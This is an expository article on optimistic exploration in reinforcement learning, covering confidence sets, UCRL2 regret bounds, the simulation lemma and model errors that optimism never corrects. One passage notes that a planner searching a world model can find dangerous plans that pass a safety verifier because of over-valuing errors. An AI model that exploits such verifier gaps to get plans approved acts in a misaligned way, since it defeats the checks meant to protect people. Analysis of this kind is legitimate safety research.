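# Optimistic exploration and the model errors it never corrects

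## What are a confidence set and an optimistic planner?

Optimistic exploration is a strategy in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A learner that follows the strategy keeps every model of its surroundings that still fits the data, and acts on the one that predicts the most reward. It sees only the results of its own actions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a monograph on the theory, gives the example of a doctor who sees how a patient responds to one treatment but never how the same patient would have responded to another. So a learner can correct its model only in the places it visits, and it uses that model to choose which places to visit. The question is why some mistakes lead the learner to where it can discover them, while others may keep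 it away for good.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the learner is in some state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a next state. The probabilities of the possible next states, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and action. A world model describes what each action leads to in each situation, which in an MDP means the rewards and the transition probabilities.

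Suppose a delivery robot has two states, at the depot and in the mud. At the depot, it can take the road or the shortcut. Taking the road earns a reward of 1/2 and always brings the robot back to the depot. Taking the shortcut earns 1, but with probability $p$ the robot ends up in the mud. In the mud, it can only dig, which earns nothing and returns it to the depot with probability 1/2 at each step.

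A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and its value is the reward the learner can expect from following it. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to measure value: the total over a fixed number of steps, a sum in which later rewards count for less, or the long-run average per step. The long-run average is the simplest for the robot. Always taking the road has a value of 1/2. Each shortcut trip takes one step plus an average of $2p$ steps of digging, so always taking the shortcut has a value of $1/(1+2p)$. If the true $p$ is 1/4, that value is 2/3 and the shortcut is better. The two routes tie at $p = 1/2$.

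Regret is the total reward lost compared with always following the best policy. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, compute it as the number of steps times the best achievable average reward per step, minus the rewards the learner collected. A robot that keeps to the road for 600 steps collects a reward of 300, while the best policy would collect 400 on average, so its regret is 100. If it always keeps to the road, its regret grows in proportion to time. Theorists count a learner as successful when regret grows more slowly than that, because the loss per step then shrinks towards zero.

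### Building the set

The model class is the set of all models the learner can consider. If the robot knows everything about its world except $p$, its class has one model for each value of $p$ between 0 and 1. The confidence set is the part of the class that the learner has not ruled out, given its data and assumptions. It starts as the whole class and usually shrinks.

Realizability is the assumption that the true world is one of the models in the class. When this assumption fails, the class is misspecified, and the confidence set can never contain the true model, however much data is collected. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis on learning without this assumption, describes realizability as universal in work on large problems that uses models or value estimates.

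UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, shows how a learner can build such a set from counts. For each state $s$ and action $a$ it records the number of visits $N(s,a)$, the average reward $\hat r(s,a)$ and the observed frequencies $\hat p(\cdot|s,a)$ of the next states. It then keeps every MDP whose rewards $\tilde r$ and transition probabilities $\tilde p$ satisfy

$$|\tilde r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)| \le \sqrt{\frac{7\log(2SAt/\delta)}{2\max\{1,N(s,a)\}}}$$

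$$\|\tilde p(\cdot|s,a)-\hat p(\cdot|s,a)\|_1 \le \sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)}{\max\{1,N(s,a)\}}}$$

for every state and action. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $t$ is the current step, and the double bars add up the absolute differences over all next states. Each condition is an estimate with a radius around it.

The radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits. For the robot, with $\delta = 0.05$ at step 20,000, the interval for $p$ is the estimate plus or minus 0.5 after 400 shortcut trips, 0.25 after 1,600, and 0.1 after 10,000. These intervals are wide, and most people would accept an estimate after fewer trips than UCRL2 requires. The step count $t$ is inside the logarithm, so the radius for an action slowly widens again if the learner stops taking it.

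The designer chooses $\delta$, the failure probability. Jaksch and colleagues show that at step $t$ the true MDP lies outside the set with probability below $\delta/(15t^6)$. Over all steps, these probabilities add up to less than $\delta/10$. The rest of $\delta$ allows for unlucky sequences of rewards and transitions, which can also make their regret guarantee fail. With $\delta = 0.05$, the guarantee fails in at most one run in twenty.

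This covers only bad luck in the data. UCRL2's class contains every MDP with the given states and actions, about as broad as such a class can be, but the proof still assumes that the list of states is right and that the probabilities stay fixed. If the shortcut gets muddier through the winter, the probabilities change, and $\delta$ no longer bounds the chance that the confidence set excludes the true MDP.

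### The optimistic loop

An optimistic planner follows the plan that scores best in the most favourable model in the confidence set. UCRL2 does this in episodes, and keeps the same policy throughout each one.

1. It builds the confidence set from all the data before the episode.
2. It searches for the best combination of a policy and a model from the set. The procedure is an extension of value iteration, the standard method of computing values by working backwards from later rewards to earlier choices. UCRL2 gives each action the highest reward its interval allows. It also shifts as much probability as the radius permits towards the most valuable next state, taking it from the least valuable ones.
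3. It runs the resulting policy in the real world. The episode ends once the learner has tried some action, in some state, as often within the episode as in all the time before it.
4. It adds the new observations to its counts and goes back to the first step.

Suppose three of the robot's first four shortcut trips end in the mud, which happens about one time in twenty if the true $p$ is 1/4. The best guess for $p$ is then 3/4, which would make the shortcut worth 0.4, less than the road. But after four trips the radius is still so large that the confidence set includes every value from 0 to 1. In the most favourable model $p$ is 0 and the shortcut is worth 1, so the robot takes the shortcut again and collects a fifth observation.

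Many algorithms plan with their best guess instead of writing down a set of models, and add a bonus to the reward of each action that is larger for actions with few visits. One such method in the survey by Belomystny and colleagues, UCBVI, uses a bonus that falls with the square root of the visit count, just as UCRL2's radius does. In *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Neu and Pike-Burke proved that, for finite MDPs and a broad family of confidence sets, planning in the most favourable model gives the same result as planning in the best guess with suitable bonuses, and that the shape of the set determines the size of the bonus.

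### Best guess and worst case

A greedy learner acts on the single model that fits the data best. After the same unlucky start, it scores the shortcut at 0.4 and the road at 0.5, so it takes the road. Taking the road gives it no information about the shortcut, so the shortcut's score stays at 0.4 and the robot loses 1/6 per step from then on. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives a simpler example. One option always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A greedy learner that tries each option once has a 1/4 chance of getting 0 from the better option, and if that happens it never tries that option again.

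Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when this can happen. Their basic setting is the bandit problem, an MDP with a single state, and a finite class of models that includes the true one. They call a model in the class a decoy if its best option is actually inferior and it predicts that option's reward correctly. If the class contains a decoy, a greedy learner that starts with one sample of each option has some chance, possibly very small, of settling on the inferior option forever. If there is no decoy, greedy learning succeeds whatever data it starts from. The robot's model with $p = 3/4$ fits the description of a decoy. Its best action is the road, and all its predictions about the road are true, so driving on the road can never provide evidence against it.

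A pessimistic planner judges each plan by the least favourable model in the confidence set. Here that model has $p = 1$, which makes the shortcut worth 1/3, so a pessimistic robot takes the road. It would still take the road if its first four shortcut trips had all stayed dry, because four trips do not rule out $p = 1$. A greedy robot would have switched to the shortcut.

Researchers mostly recommend pessimism for offline learning, where the learner has only a fixed set of data. Steier (2026) says in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that such a learner cannot choose what its data cover and has to protect itself against the gaps. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving system trained on logged journeys, which should avoid risky manoeuvres that rarely appear in the logs.

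There is a guarantee for this too. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) derives it in two lines. Let $\hat V$ be an estimate that never exceeds the true value $V$ of any policy, let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest $\hat V$, and let $\pi^\star$ be the truly best one. Then

$$V(\pi^\star)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi^\star)-\hat V(\pi^\star).$$

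The learner loses no more than the amount by which it underestimates the best policy. This bound is good when the data cover the best policy well. The robot's data don't, and the pessimistic rule doesn't direct it to collect more.

### Four kinds of error

An error is admitted if the learner's best guess is wrong but some model in the confidence set gives the correct answer, and excluded if every model in the set gives the wrong answer. Either kind can be over-valuing, which makes an option look better than it is, or under-valuing, which makes it look worse. The robot can make all four kinds of error.

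| | Over-valuing | Under-valuing |
|---|---|---|
| **Admitted** | The true $p$ is 3/4, but the first two shortcut trips stay dry. The best guess is 0, and the set still contains 3/4. | The true $p$ is 1/4, but three of the first four trips end in the mud. The best guess is 3/4, and the set still contains 1/4. |
| **Excluded** | Digging really frees the robot one time in ten. Every model in the class fixes the chance at one in two. | A gate behind the depot opens onto a dry lane that earns 1 per trip. In every model in the class the gate is locked and trying it earns 0. |

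A confidence set can include the true value of one quantity but not of another. In the digging example, the set may well contain the right value of $p$ even though every model in it has the wrong chance of getting out.

The digging error also shows a limit of pessimism. With $p = 1/4$ and a one-in-ten chance of getting free, the shortcut's true value is about 0.29. Under the least favourable model in the robot's set, with $p = 1$, its value is still 1/3. Judging by the worst case protects the robot only against the models in its set, and all of them overestimate the shortcut's value.

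Excluded errors can come from a misspecified class, as both of the robot's errors do. They can also occur when the class contains the true model, either because unlucky data leave that model outside the confidence set ($\delta$ is meant to limit the probability of this) or because the designer uses a radius too small for the amount of data.

These distinctions matter beyond regret because a world model can also be used to certify that an AI system is safe. In guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for systems that come with a proof of safety, a verifier checks plans against such a model before the system may carry them out. A planner searches the same model for plans that pass the check and promise a high reward. This search tends to turn up over-valuing errors, since a plan that is dangerous in the world but harmless in the model can pass with a high score. A pessimistic verifier has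 grounds to refuse such a plan only if at least one model in the confidence set gets the danger right. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* points out that realizability can be difficult to verify in practice, and that even mild misspecification sometimes makes learning guarantees break down catastrophically. The thesis is about learning algorithms and does not discuss safety certificates, but a certificate that relies on a confidence set also needs that set to contain the truth.

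## How does optimism find and correct the errors its set admits?

If the confidence set contains the true model, an optimistic learner loses reward only when its plan earns less than predicted. That shortfall is also evidence against the model used to make the plan. Most guarantees for optimistic learning are versions of this argument, which begins by splitting the regret into two parts.

Suppose the learner acts in episodes of $H$ steps that all begin in the same state. (UCRL2's episodes vary in length, but the idea carries over.) Let $\tilde V$ be the value it predicts for its chosen policy $\pi$, $V^\pi$ the value of that policy in the real world, and $V^*$ the value of the truly best policy. The regret of the episode is

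$$V^*-V^\pi=(V^*-\tilde V)+(\tilde V-V^\pi).$$

This holds for any number $\tilde V$, because $\tilde V$ cancels. The underestimate is $V^*-\tilde V$, which is positive when the learner's prediction is lower than what the best policy would earn. The disappointment is $\tilde V-V^\pi$, the amount by which the chosen policy falls short of the prediction.

The prediction $\tilde V$ is the highest value over all pairs of a model in the set and a policy. If the set contains the true model, one of those pairs is the true model with its best policy, which has value $V^*$. So $\tilde V\ge V^*$, the underestimate is zero or negative, and the regret is at most the disappointment. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) splits the regret in the same way for a harder problem, in which the learner cannot see the state directly.

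The split is useful because the learner can measure its disappointment by comparing its rewards with its prediction, whereas the underestimate depends on $V^*$, which it doesn't know. The greedy robot that has given up on the shortcut predicts 1/2 per step from the road and gets 1/2. Its disappointment is zero, so its whole regret of 1/6 per step is underestimate. A pessimistic planner has the same problem, since its regret also comes from undervaluing the best policy.

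### Tracing a disappointment to its source

The disappointment is a single number for a whole episode. A result called the simulation lemma breaks it down into prediction errors at single steps. Let $\tilde V_h(s)$ be the value that the optimistic model gives to being in state $s$ at step $h$ and following $\pi$ from there, and let $V^\pi_h(s)$ be the real value. Write $\tilde r$ and $\tilde p$ for the model's rewards and transition probabilities, and $r$ and $p$ for the true ones. The error at one step is

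$$e_h(s,a)=\tilde r(s,a)-r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\big(\tilde p(s'|s,a)-p(s'|s,a)\big)\,\tilde V_{h+1}(s').$$

A mistaken transition probability therefore matters only as far as the model values the possible next states differently. Subtracting the real value from the predicted one, with $a=\pi(s)$, gives

$$\tilde V_h(s)-V^\pi_h(s)=e_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big(\tilde V_{h+1}(s')-V^\pi_{h+1}(s')\big).$$

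The bracket on the right is the same kind of difference one step later. Expanding it again and again until the episode ends leaves

$$\tilde V-V^\pi=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}e_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

where the average is over real episodes under $\pi$. The lemma in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* holds for any two MDPs, in either order, so one could also average over simulated episodes. That version would be little help to the learner, which collects its data in the real world.

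Suppose the delivery robot's episodes last three steps. The true chance of mud is 1/4, but the most favourable model puts it at 0. The robot therefore plans to use the shortcut whenever it is at the depot, and predicts a total of 3. The real average is 2.4375. At the first step, the model misses a 1/4 chance of landing in a state worth 1.5 less, which is an error of 0.375. At the second step, the same mistake produces an error of 0.25 if the robot is at the depot, which happens three times in four, so it adds 0.1875 on average. At the third step, the mud no longer matters. The errors add up to 0.5625, the full difference between the predicted total and the real average.

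The robot has no regret here, since the shortcut is the best choice at every step. The underestimate is −0.5625, which cancels the disappointment. Whenever an optimistic learner chooses badly, it is also wrong about its reward, though it can be wrong about its reward even if it chose well.

According to *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Linear Function Approximation* (2019), an optimistic plan leads either to lower regret in the next episode or to visits to new states and actions. If the learner has visited every state on the plan's path many times, the models left in its set nearly agree there, so the errors and the regret are small. Large errors can occur only where the learner has little data, and the episode adds data there.

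Small errors can add up, though. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to work on exploration by Kearns and Singh in 2002 and work out how large the total can be. They use a discount factor $\gamma$, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its size. If the rewards are right and the model misplaces at most a fraction $\eta$ of the probability at each step, the value can be off by at most

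$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\eta)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards up to 1, the highest possible value is 100. Misplacing 1% of the probability at each step can then shift the value by almost 50. The older bound for the same case is 99, which barely limits the error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from such tightness results that better guarantees have to come from how one trains the model, because refining the analysis of the value gap would gain little.

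Lobel and Parr also consider a planner that uses a single approximate model. Their bound on its loss requires the model to be accurate about both the policy the planner runs and the truly best policy, but the planner collects data only on the policy it runs. Optimism removes the need for accuracy about the best policy, because overrating that policy does no harm by itself, and an optimistic planner never underrates it if its set of models contains the true one.

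### Counting the disappointments

The number of times an optimistic learner can earn less reward than it predicted is easiest to count when there are $N$ models, one of them true, and no randomness. Each model then predicts one exact sequence of states and rewards for each plan, and the learner deletes a model as soon as an observation contradicts it.

If an episode earns less than $V^*$, it also earns less than the prediction $\tilde V$, which was at least $V^*$. Something the learner observed must therefore differ from what the chosen model predicted, so the learner deletes that model. It never deletes the true model, because no observation contradicts it. There are $N-1$ false models, so at most $N-1$ episodes can be suboptimal.

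Suppose a learner opens one of three doors in each episode. Door 1 has a known reward of 5. The rewards for doors 2 and 3 could be (0,0), (9,0), (0,8) or (9,8), and the true rewards are (0,8).

| Episode | Models left at the start | Choice | Predicted | Received | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0), (9,0), (0,8), (9,8) | Door 2 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | (0,0), (0,8) | Door 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 and later | (0,8) | Door 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

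In the first episode the underestimate is 8 − 9 = −1 and the disappointment is 9, which gives a regret of 8. That disappointment eliminates both models in which door 2 gives 9. The learner then tries door 3, gets what it predicted and stays there, so its total regret is 8 however long the game lasts. A greedy learner whose best guess was (0,0) would open door 1 every time and lose 3 per episode, so its regret would pass 8 in the third episode, when it reached 9.

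The bound allowed three suboptimal episodes and the learner needed one, because opening door 2 tests a fact that two models share. Twenty uncertain doors with two possible payoffs each give more than a million models, but the learner can be disappointed at most twenty times, once per door. A prediction about one door is an example of what Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, call a law. They prove bounds that grow with the number of laws instead of the number of models. They note that for a class without such structure, a bound proportional to the number of models is the best possible in general. MDPs have this structure because one visit to a state is evidence about every model that gets that state wrong.

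The same two researchers had already used the elimination argument in a much more general setting. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, allow worlds that depend on the entire past and never reset to a starting state. With discounting, the learner's policy can fall short of the best one by more than $\varepsilon$ only during a limited stretch before each contradiction. The 2015 version of the bound allows at most

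$$(N-1)\,\frac{\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}}{1-\gamma}$$

such steps. With four models, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, that is about 1,380. Without resets, however, "best" means the best that is still possible after everything the learner has done. If its first action ruins all its prospects, it counts as optimal from then on.

### Noisy worlds

In a noisy world a single observation rarely rules out a model. In the 2012 paper by Sunehag and Hutter, the learner therefore drops a model only when the data's probability under that model falls below a fraction $z$ of its probability under the best-fitting model. With $N$ models, the true one survives this test forever with probability at least $1-z(N-1)$, which is 97% for four models and $z=0.01$. For each false model, either its likelihood relative to the true one falls towards zero and the learner drops it, or the value it predicts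 for the learner's current policy converges to the real value. So the learner eventually comes within any chosen distance of the best policy, although the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes.

UCRL2 comes with a rate. Jaksch and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret after $T$ steps is at most

$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}.$$

$S$ and $A$ are again the numbers of states and actions. $D$ is the diameter, which is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. For the robot with $p=1/4$, getting between the depot and the mud takes four steps on average in one direction and two in the other, so $D=4$.

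The factors come from adding up the one-step errors. The radius at a state and action with $N$ visits is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so its sum over those visits is proportional to $\sqrt N$. The total over all $SA$ state-action pairs is largest when the learner spreads its $T$ steps evenly among them, which gives $\sqrt{SAT}$. Estimating a whole distribution over next states makes the radius larger by a factor of $\sqrt S$, so the total becomes $S\sqrt{AT}$. The logarithm also comes from the radius, which includes it so that the set rarely fails to contain the true model.

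The diameter $D$ limits how much reward the learner can lose from errors in the transition probabilities. A wrong transition reduces reward by at most the difference in value between the best and the worst next state. That difference is at most $D$, because the learner could travel from the worst state to the best in at most $D$ steps on average, losing at most 1 in reward per step. If some state had no way out, $D$ would be infinite and the bound would not limit the loss.

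Apart from the logarithm, regret grows as $\sqrt T$, so running four times as long doubles the regret and halves the average loss per step. But the constants are large. For the robot with $\delta=0.05$, the bound drops below the regret of never leaving the road only after about 115 million steps. The bound covers every MDP with the same $D$, $S$ and $A$, so it must be loose for one this simple.

Jaksch and colleagues also show that, for large enough problems, no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. Part of the gap between this limit and UCRL2's guarantee comes from UCRL2's method. Neu and Pike-Burke list later algorithms for fixed-length episodes, including UCBVI, that match the corresponding lower bound up to logarithms once $T$ is large enough. A learner may not need an accurate model. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) analyses the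 average performance, over a prior distribution of MDPs, of a method that adds random noise to its value estimates. The number of episodes the method needs to come close to the best policy grows in proportion to the number of states, while the number of samples needed to learn all the transition probabilities grows with the square of the number of states.

For bandits, the proof becomes very short. Many optimistic bandit algorithms score each option by its average reward so far plus a radius, and choose the highest. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reduces the proofs for several of them to one condition: with high probability, every average stays within its radius of the option's true mean throughout, and the radius shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples. The theorem covers standard UCB, a variant that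 uses reward variance, and versions that share information between a finite number of options. It doesn't cover rewards chosen by an adversary or, in general, problems where the best option changes with the context.

Suppose the condition holds, and an option's true mean is $\Delta$ below the best mean $\mu^*$. The best option's score is never below $\mu^*$, and the inferior option's score is at most its own mean plus two radii. Once two radii are smaller than $\Delta$, the inferior option's score is below $\mu^*$, so the learner cannot choose it again. With two options, rewards between 0 and 1, a gap of 1/2 and 10,000 rounds, this happens after about 80 samples of the inferior option. In general, an inferior option adds total regret on the order of $\log(T)/\Delta$ over $T$ rounds. Krishnamurthy's version of this step instead requires the best option's average to be within $\Delta/4$ of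 its mean, which the condition doesn't ensure while that option has few samples. Comparing the scores directly avoids this problem, and the theorem still holds.

### Where the proof needs the truth

The elimination count relies twice on the assumption that the set contains the true model. This assumption ensures that $\tilde V$ is at least $V^*$ and that one model survives every deletion. Without it, the learner could delete all $N$ models and have none left to plan with.

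The proof for UCRL2 relies more heavily on the assumption that the set contains the true model. The assumption rules out an underestimate, apart from a small planning tolerance. It also limits differences in value to $D$, because the optimistic planner can then use every real route. Finally, it makes the errors shrink with more visits. The optimistic model is within one radius of the observed frequencies, so if the true model is too, the two are at most two radii apart, and the radius shrinks as visits accumulate. Jaksch and colleagues allow for sets that miss the true model by chance. Even if the set misses it at each of the first $T^{1/4}$ steps, this adds at most about $\sqrt T$ to the regret, and later misses are very unlikely.

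To rule out an underestimate, the set only needs to contain, in every round, some model whose best policy has a value of at least $V^*$. The set doesn't have to contain the true model, because this model can be wrong about everything else and can differ between rounds. A set can meet this condition at first and fail it later. For example, the three-door class without (0,8) meets it in the first episode but fails it as soon as door 2 gives no reward.

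Several algorithms use this. Neu and Pike-Burke show that a learner can replace its exploration bonuses with larger ones that are easier to compute and still have a regret guarantee. In *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) have the learner draw a model at random instead of using a hard set, with more weight on models that fit the data and on models that predict a high value. Their analysis starts from the same identity, averaged over the draw, so the predictions only need to be high enough on average.

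Adding a model that nobody believes can even help a learner explore. Sunehag and Hutter describe a line of six states with the learner at the left end. Each step in the four middle states gives a reward of −1, and the right end gives either +1 or −1. A learner that plans with an average of these two possibilities, and discounts the future moderately, never goes to the right end. If the designer adds a third possibility to the average, with a huge reward at the right end, the averaged model becomes more favourable than either of the original two, and the learner goes there and finds out what the reward is.

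But the disappointment still has to shrink, so the theorem that Sunehag and Hutter prove under the weaker condition also requires each model to give every possible history at least some fixed fraction of its true probability. This makes the models' predictions converge to the truth along the path the learner actually follows. For linear bandits, Krishnamurthy describes a different way to succeed without the true model. The class may be wrong about each option, as long as the error is less than half of that option's gap to the best one.

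The robot whose models all overstate its chance of digging free has no such protection. All its models value the road correctly at 1/2, which is the true optimum in this case, so $\tilde V$ is never below $V^*$. As the robot learns that $p$ is 1/4, it predicts close to 2/3 per step from the shortcut but actually earns about 0.29. The gap persists because the error is in the chance of digging free, which no amount of data about $p$ corrects.

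## Which admitted errors does optimism leave uncorrected?

Even a learner whose set of models always contains the truth can keep a wrong model forever. Suppose that door 2 gives 9 in the three-door example. The learner opens door 2 first, receives the 9 it predicted and stays there. Two models are left, (9,0) and (9,8), which disagree about door 3. The learner never opens door 3 to find out which one is right, because both predict less than 9 there.

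To correct an error, a learner needs both a set of models that contains the right answer and a reason to collect the evidence. Optimism gives it a reason to collect evidence about an option only while some model in the set makes that option part of the best plan.

### Options that can no longer be the best

Suppose rewards are noisy but always lie between 0 and 1. The learner knows that one option pays 0.5 on average, but not that the other pays 0.3. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from the true mean, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that after $n$ trials the true mean is no higher than

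$$\text{average so far}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $\delta=0.01$ and data that average 0.3, this upper limit drops below 0.5 at the 58th trial, and the learner abandons the option. The inequality also gives a lower limit, so the learner is left with an interval of about 0.3 ± 0.2. The learner never finds out whether the option pays, say, 0.15 or 0.45. An error in its best guess, in either direction, does not reduce its reward, because the known option is better.

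Hoeffding's inequality holds for any rewards between 0 and 1, and a bound suited to the actual rewards could be tighter. With a tighter bound, the learner would stop sooner, but the upper end of its interval would again be just below 0.5.

The figure of 58 trials is a simplification because it relies on an ordinary confidence interval. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that such an interval is valid only at a sample size fixed before anyone sees the data. A learner that checks after every trial has many chances to be misled, so it needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all hold at once with the stated probability. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes how an analyst with such a sequence can keep recalculating and use the results to decide when to stop. A simple way to build one is to allow a failure probability of $\delta/(n(n+1))$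 at trial $n$, since these probabilities add up to $\delta$. The learner then needs 189 trials instead of 58.

Many optimistic algorithms never completely stop retrying options they have abandoned. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, uses the radius $\sqrt{2\log t/n}$ at round $t$ for an option it has tried $n$ times. As with UCRL2, the radius of an abandoned option slowly widens until the algorithm tries it again. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) shows that an option with a gap of $\Delta$ to the best one gets about $2\log T/\Delta^2$ trials in $T$ rounds. For a gap of 0.2, that is about 460 trials in the first 10,000 rounds and 690 in the first million. At both points the radius is still about as large as the gap.

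The estimate is more accurate than this radius suggests. If the option's reward is either 1 or 0, the standard error after 460 trials is about 0.02. The average also tends to be too low, because the algorithm tries an option less after bad luck than after good luck. By the formula of Wang and colleagues, this bias is only about 0.005 here. They conclude that the small number of trials is the main obstacle to knowing more about a rejected option.

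To narrow the interval from ±0.2 to ±0.05 with the same $\delta$, the learner would need 922 trials of the inferior option and would lose about 184 in reward instead of 12. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, describe the extreme case, in which an experimenter who already knew the best treatment and gave it to everyone would have no regret and no data about the others. This is a problem in clinical trials, where doctors also want to know how much better one treatment is than another. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, find that minimising regret makes those differences harder to estimate.

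The conflict even affects the choice of a single best option at the end of an experiment. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the less regret an algorithm guarantees during the experiment, the larger the shortfall it must risk in its final recommendation. To shrink that shortfall as fast as possible, the learner has to give every option a fixed share of the trials, but to keep regret low, it can give the inferior options only a logarithmic number.

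In an MDP, rejecting a single action can leave a region of the model unexamined. *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (2021) gives the example of ignoring a red light, which a learner can identify as a very bad action from a few samples. After that, the learner doesn't need to distinguish between the actions available in situations it could reach only by ignoring the light, so its model of those situations can stay wrong. These errors are harmless while the reward stays the same, but they can matter if someone later uses the model for another purpose, such as checking whether a plan is safe.

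### A hope that no data can refute

An optimistic learner can also fail by endlessly trying to reach a state it can't reach. *Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty Should be Refutable* (Ortner, 2008) describes an MDP with two states. The learner starts in the first state, where neither of its two actions ever leads to the second. The transition probabilities are unknown to the learner, so its confidence set always includes models in which some action leads there with a small positive probability. Because the learner also has no data on the second state, in the most favourable model that state gives the maximum reward and the learner can stay there forever.

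If the learner judges plans by their long-run average reward, the size of the probability makes no difference, because the wait is finite and the maximum reward that follows lasts forever. The learner therefore chooses whichever action it expects to lead to the second state, even if the other action gives more reward.

The delivery robot can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the gate behind the depot is welded shut and pushing it earns nothing, but the lane behind the gate is on the robot's list of states, and its models allow any probability $p$ that a push opens the gate. After $n$ failed pushes, a value of $p$ is still compatible with the data at the 1% level if $(1-p)^n\ge 0.01$, which allows values up to about $4.6/n$. After a million failures, $p$ could still be as high as about 1 in 217,000. In a model with that value, the robot eventually gets into the lane and earns 1 per step from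 then on, so its long-run average is 1. The average on the road is only 1/2, so the robot pushes again.

The true value, $p=0$, is in the set from the beginning. It is also the robot's best guess, since no push has ever opened the gate, but the robot plans with the false model. In the regret decomposition, the robot never underestimates the best policy, but its disappointment stays at 1 per step however much data it collects. While it pushes, it collects hardly any data on the shortcut, so a wrong guess about the mud can also persist.

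Ortner relates this to the philosopher Karl Popper's demand that scientific hypotheses be refutable. No finite number of trials can refute the claim that a transition is possible. The learner could drop the claim once it becomes improbable enough, but no threshold works for every MDP, because real transition probabilities can be arbitrarily small. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) gives an example of the opposite mistake. If exits from a state are rare enough relative to the number of samples $n$, the learner may well never see one. It then takes the state for a trap and can greatly underestimate the long-run reward there.

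Discounting solves the problem by making a long wait expensive. With $\gamma=0.99$, being in the lane forever is worth 100 and taking the road forever is worth 50. Pushing the gate is better than taking the road only if

$$p>\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\approx 0.0101.$$

After 454 failed pushes, the 1% limit is below this value, so the robot goes back to the road. It may be giving up on a gate that opens once in a thousand pushes, but at this discount factor such a gate isn't worth waiting for. Episodes with a fixed number of steps have a similar effect, because a state the learner can't reach within the episode adds nothing to its reward.

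For long-run average reward, the usual solution is to assume, as Jaksch and colleagues do, that the diameter $D$ is finite, so the learner can get from any state to any other. Some policy then leads to the lane, and a robot that keeps trying will eventually reach it and observe its reward. A gate that opens once in a million pushes still satisfies the assumption, but $D$ is then at least about a million and the regret guarantee is correspondingly weak.

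Ortner shows that it isn't enough for a learner to plan only with the states it has already visited. Suppose the learner starts in the second state, where both actions lead straight to the first state, which it can never leave. After one step it has visited both states but tried only one of the two actions in the second. The other might give the maximum reward forever, so the learner again tries to get back to the second state.

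This second example is weakly communicating, which means that the states in some set (here a single state) are all reachable from one another, and the learner eventually leaves every other state for good, whatever it does. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) treats this property as sufficient for some algorithm to learn the best policy, but plain optimism is evidently not such an algorithm.

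### When the list contains unreachable states

Designers often list states that can't occur. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of a simulated taxi. Its 500 states combine every taxi position, passenger position and destination, but 100 of them are unreachable from any starting position. UCRL2 assumes that each state it has never visited gives the maximum reward, and keeps exploring to find a way to reach it.

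Their algorithm, TUCRL (Truncated Upper-Confidence for Reinforcement Learning), gives up on such states temporarily. It compares the number of times the learner has tried an action in a given state with

$$\sqrt{\frac{t}{SA}},$$

where $t$ is the current step and $S$ and $A$ are again the numbers of states and actions. If the learner has tried the action more often than this without reaching a new state, TUCRL sets the probability of reaching one to zero. The threshold rises with time, so it later reconsiders. The taxi has six actions, which makes the threshold about 32 tries at step 3 million and 63 at step 12 million. TUCRL would therefore rule out new states after an action with 40 tries at the earlier step, but allow them again by the later one.

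The shortened set may exclude the true model, since a transition that TUCRL rules out may exist. Fruit and colleagues prove that this does no lasting harm. After an initial period, with high probability, either the learner has visited every reachable state or the set still allows at least one route to an unvisited state. In the second case, the algorithm assigns the maximum reward to that state, so its prediction is at least as high as the true optimum even if the set excludes the true model.

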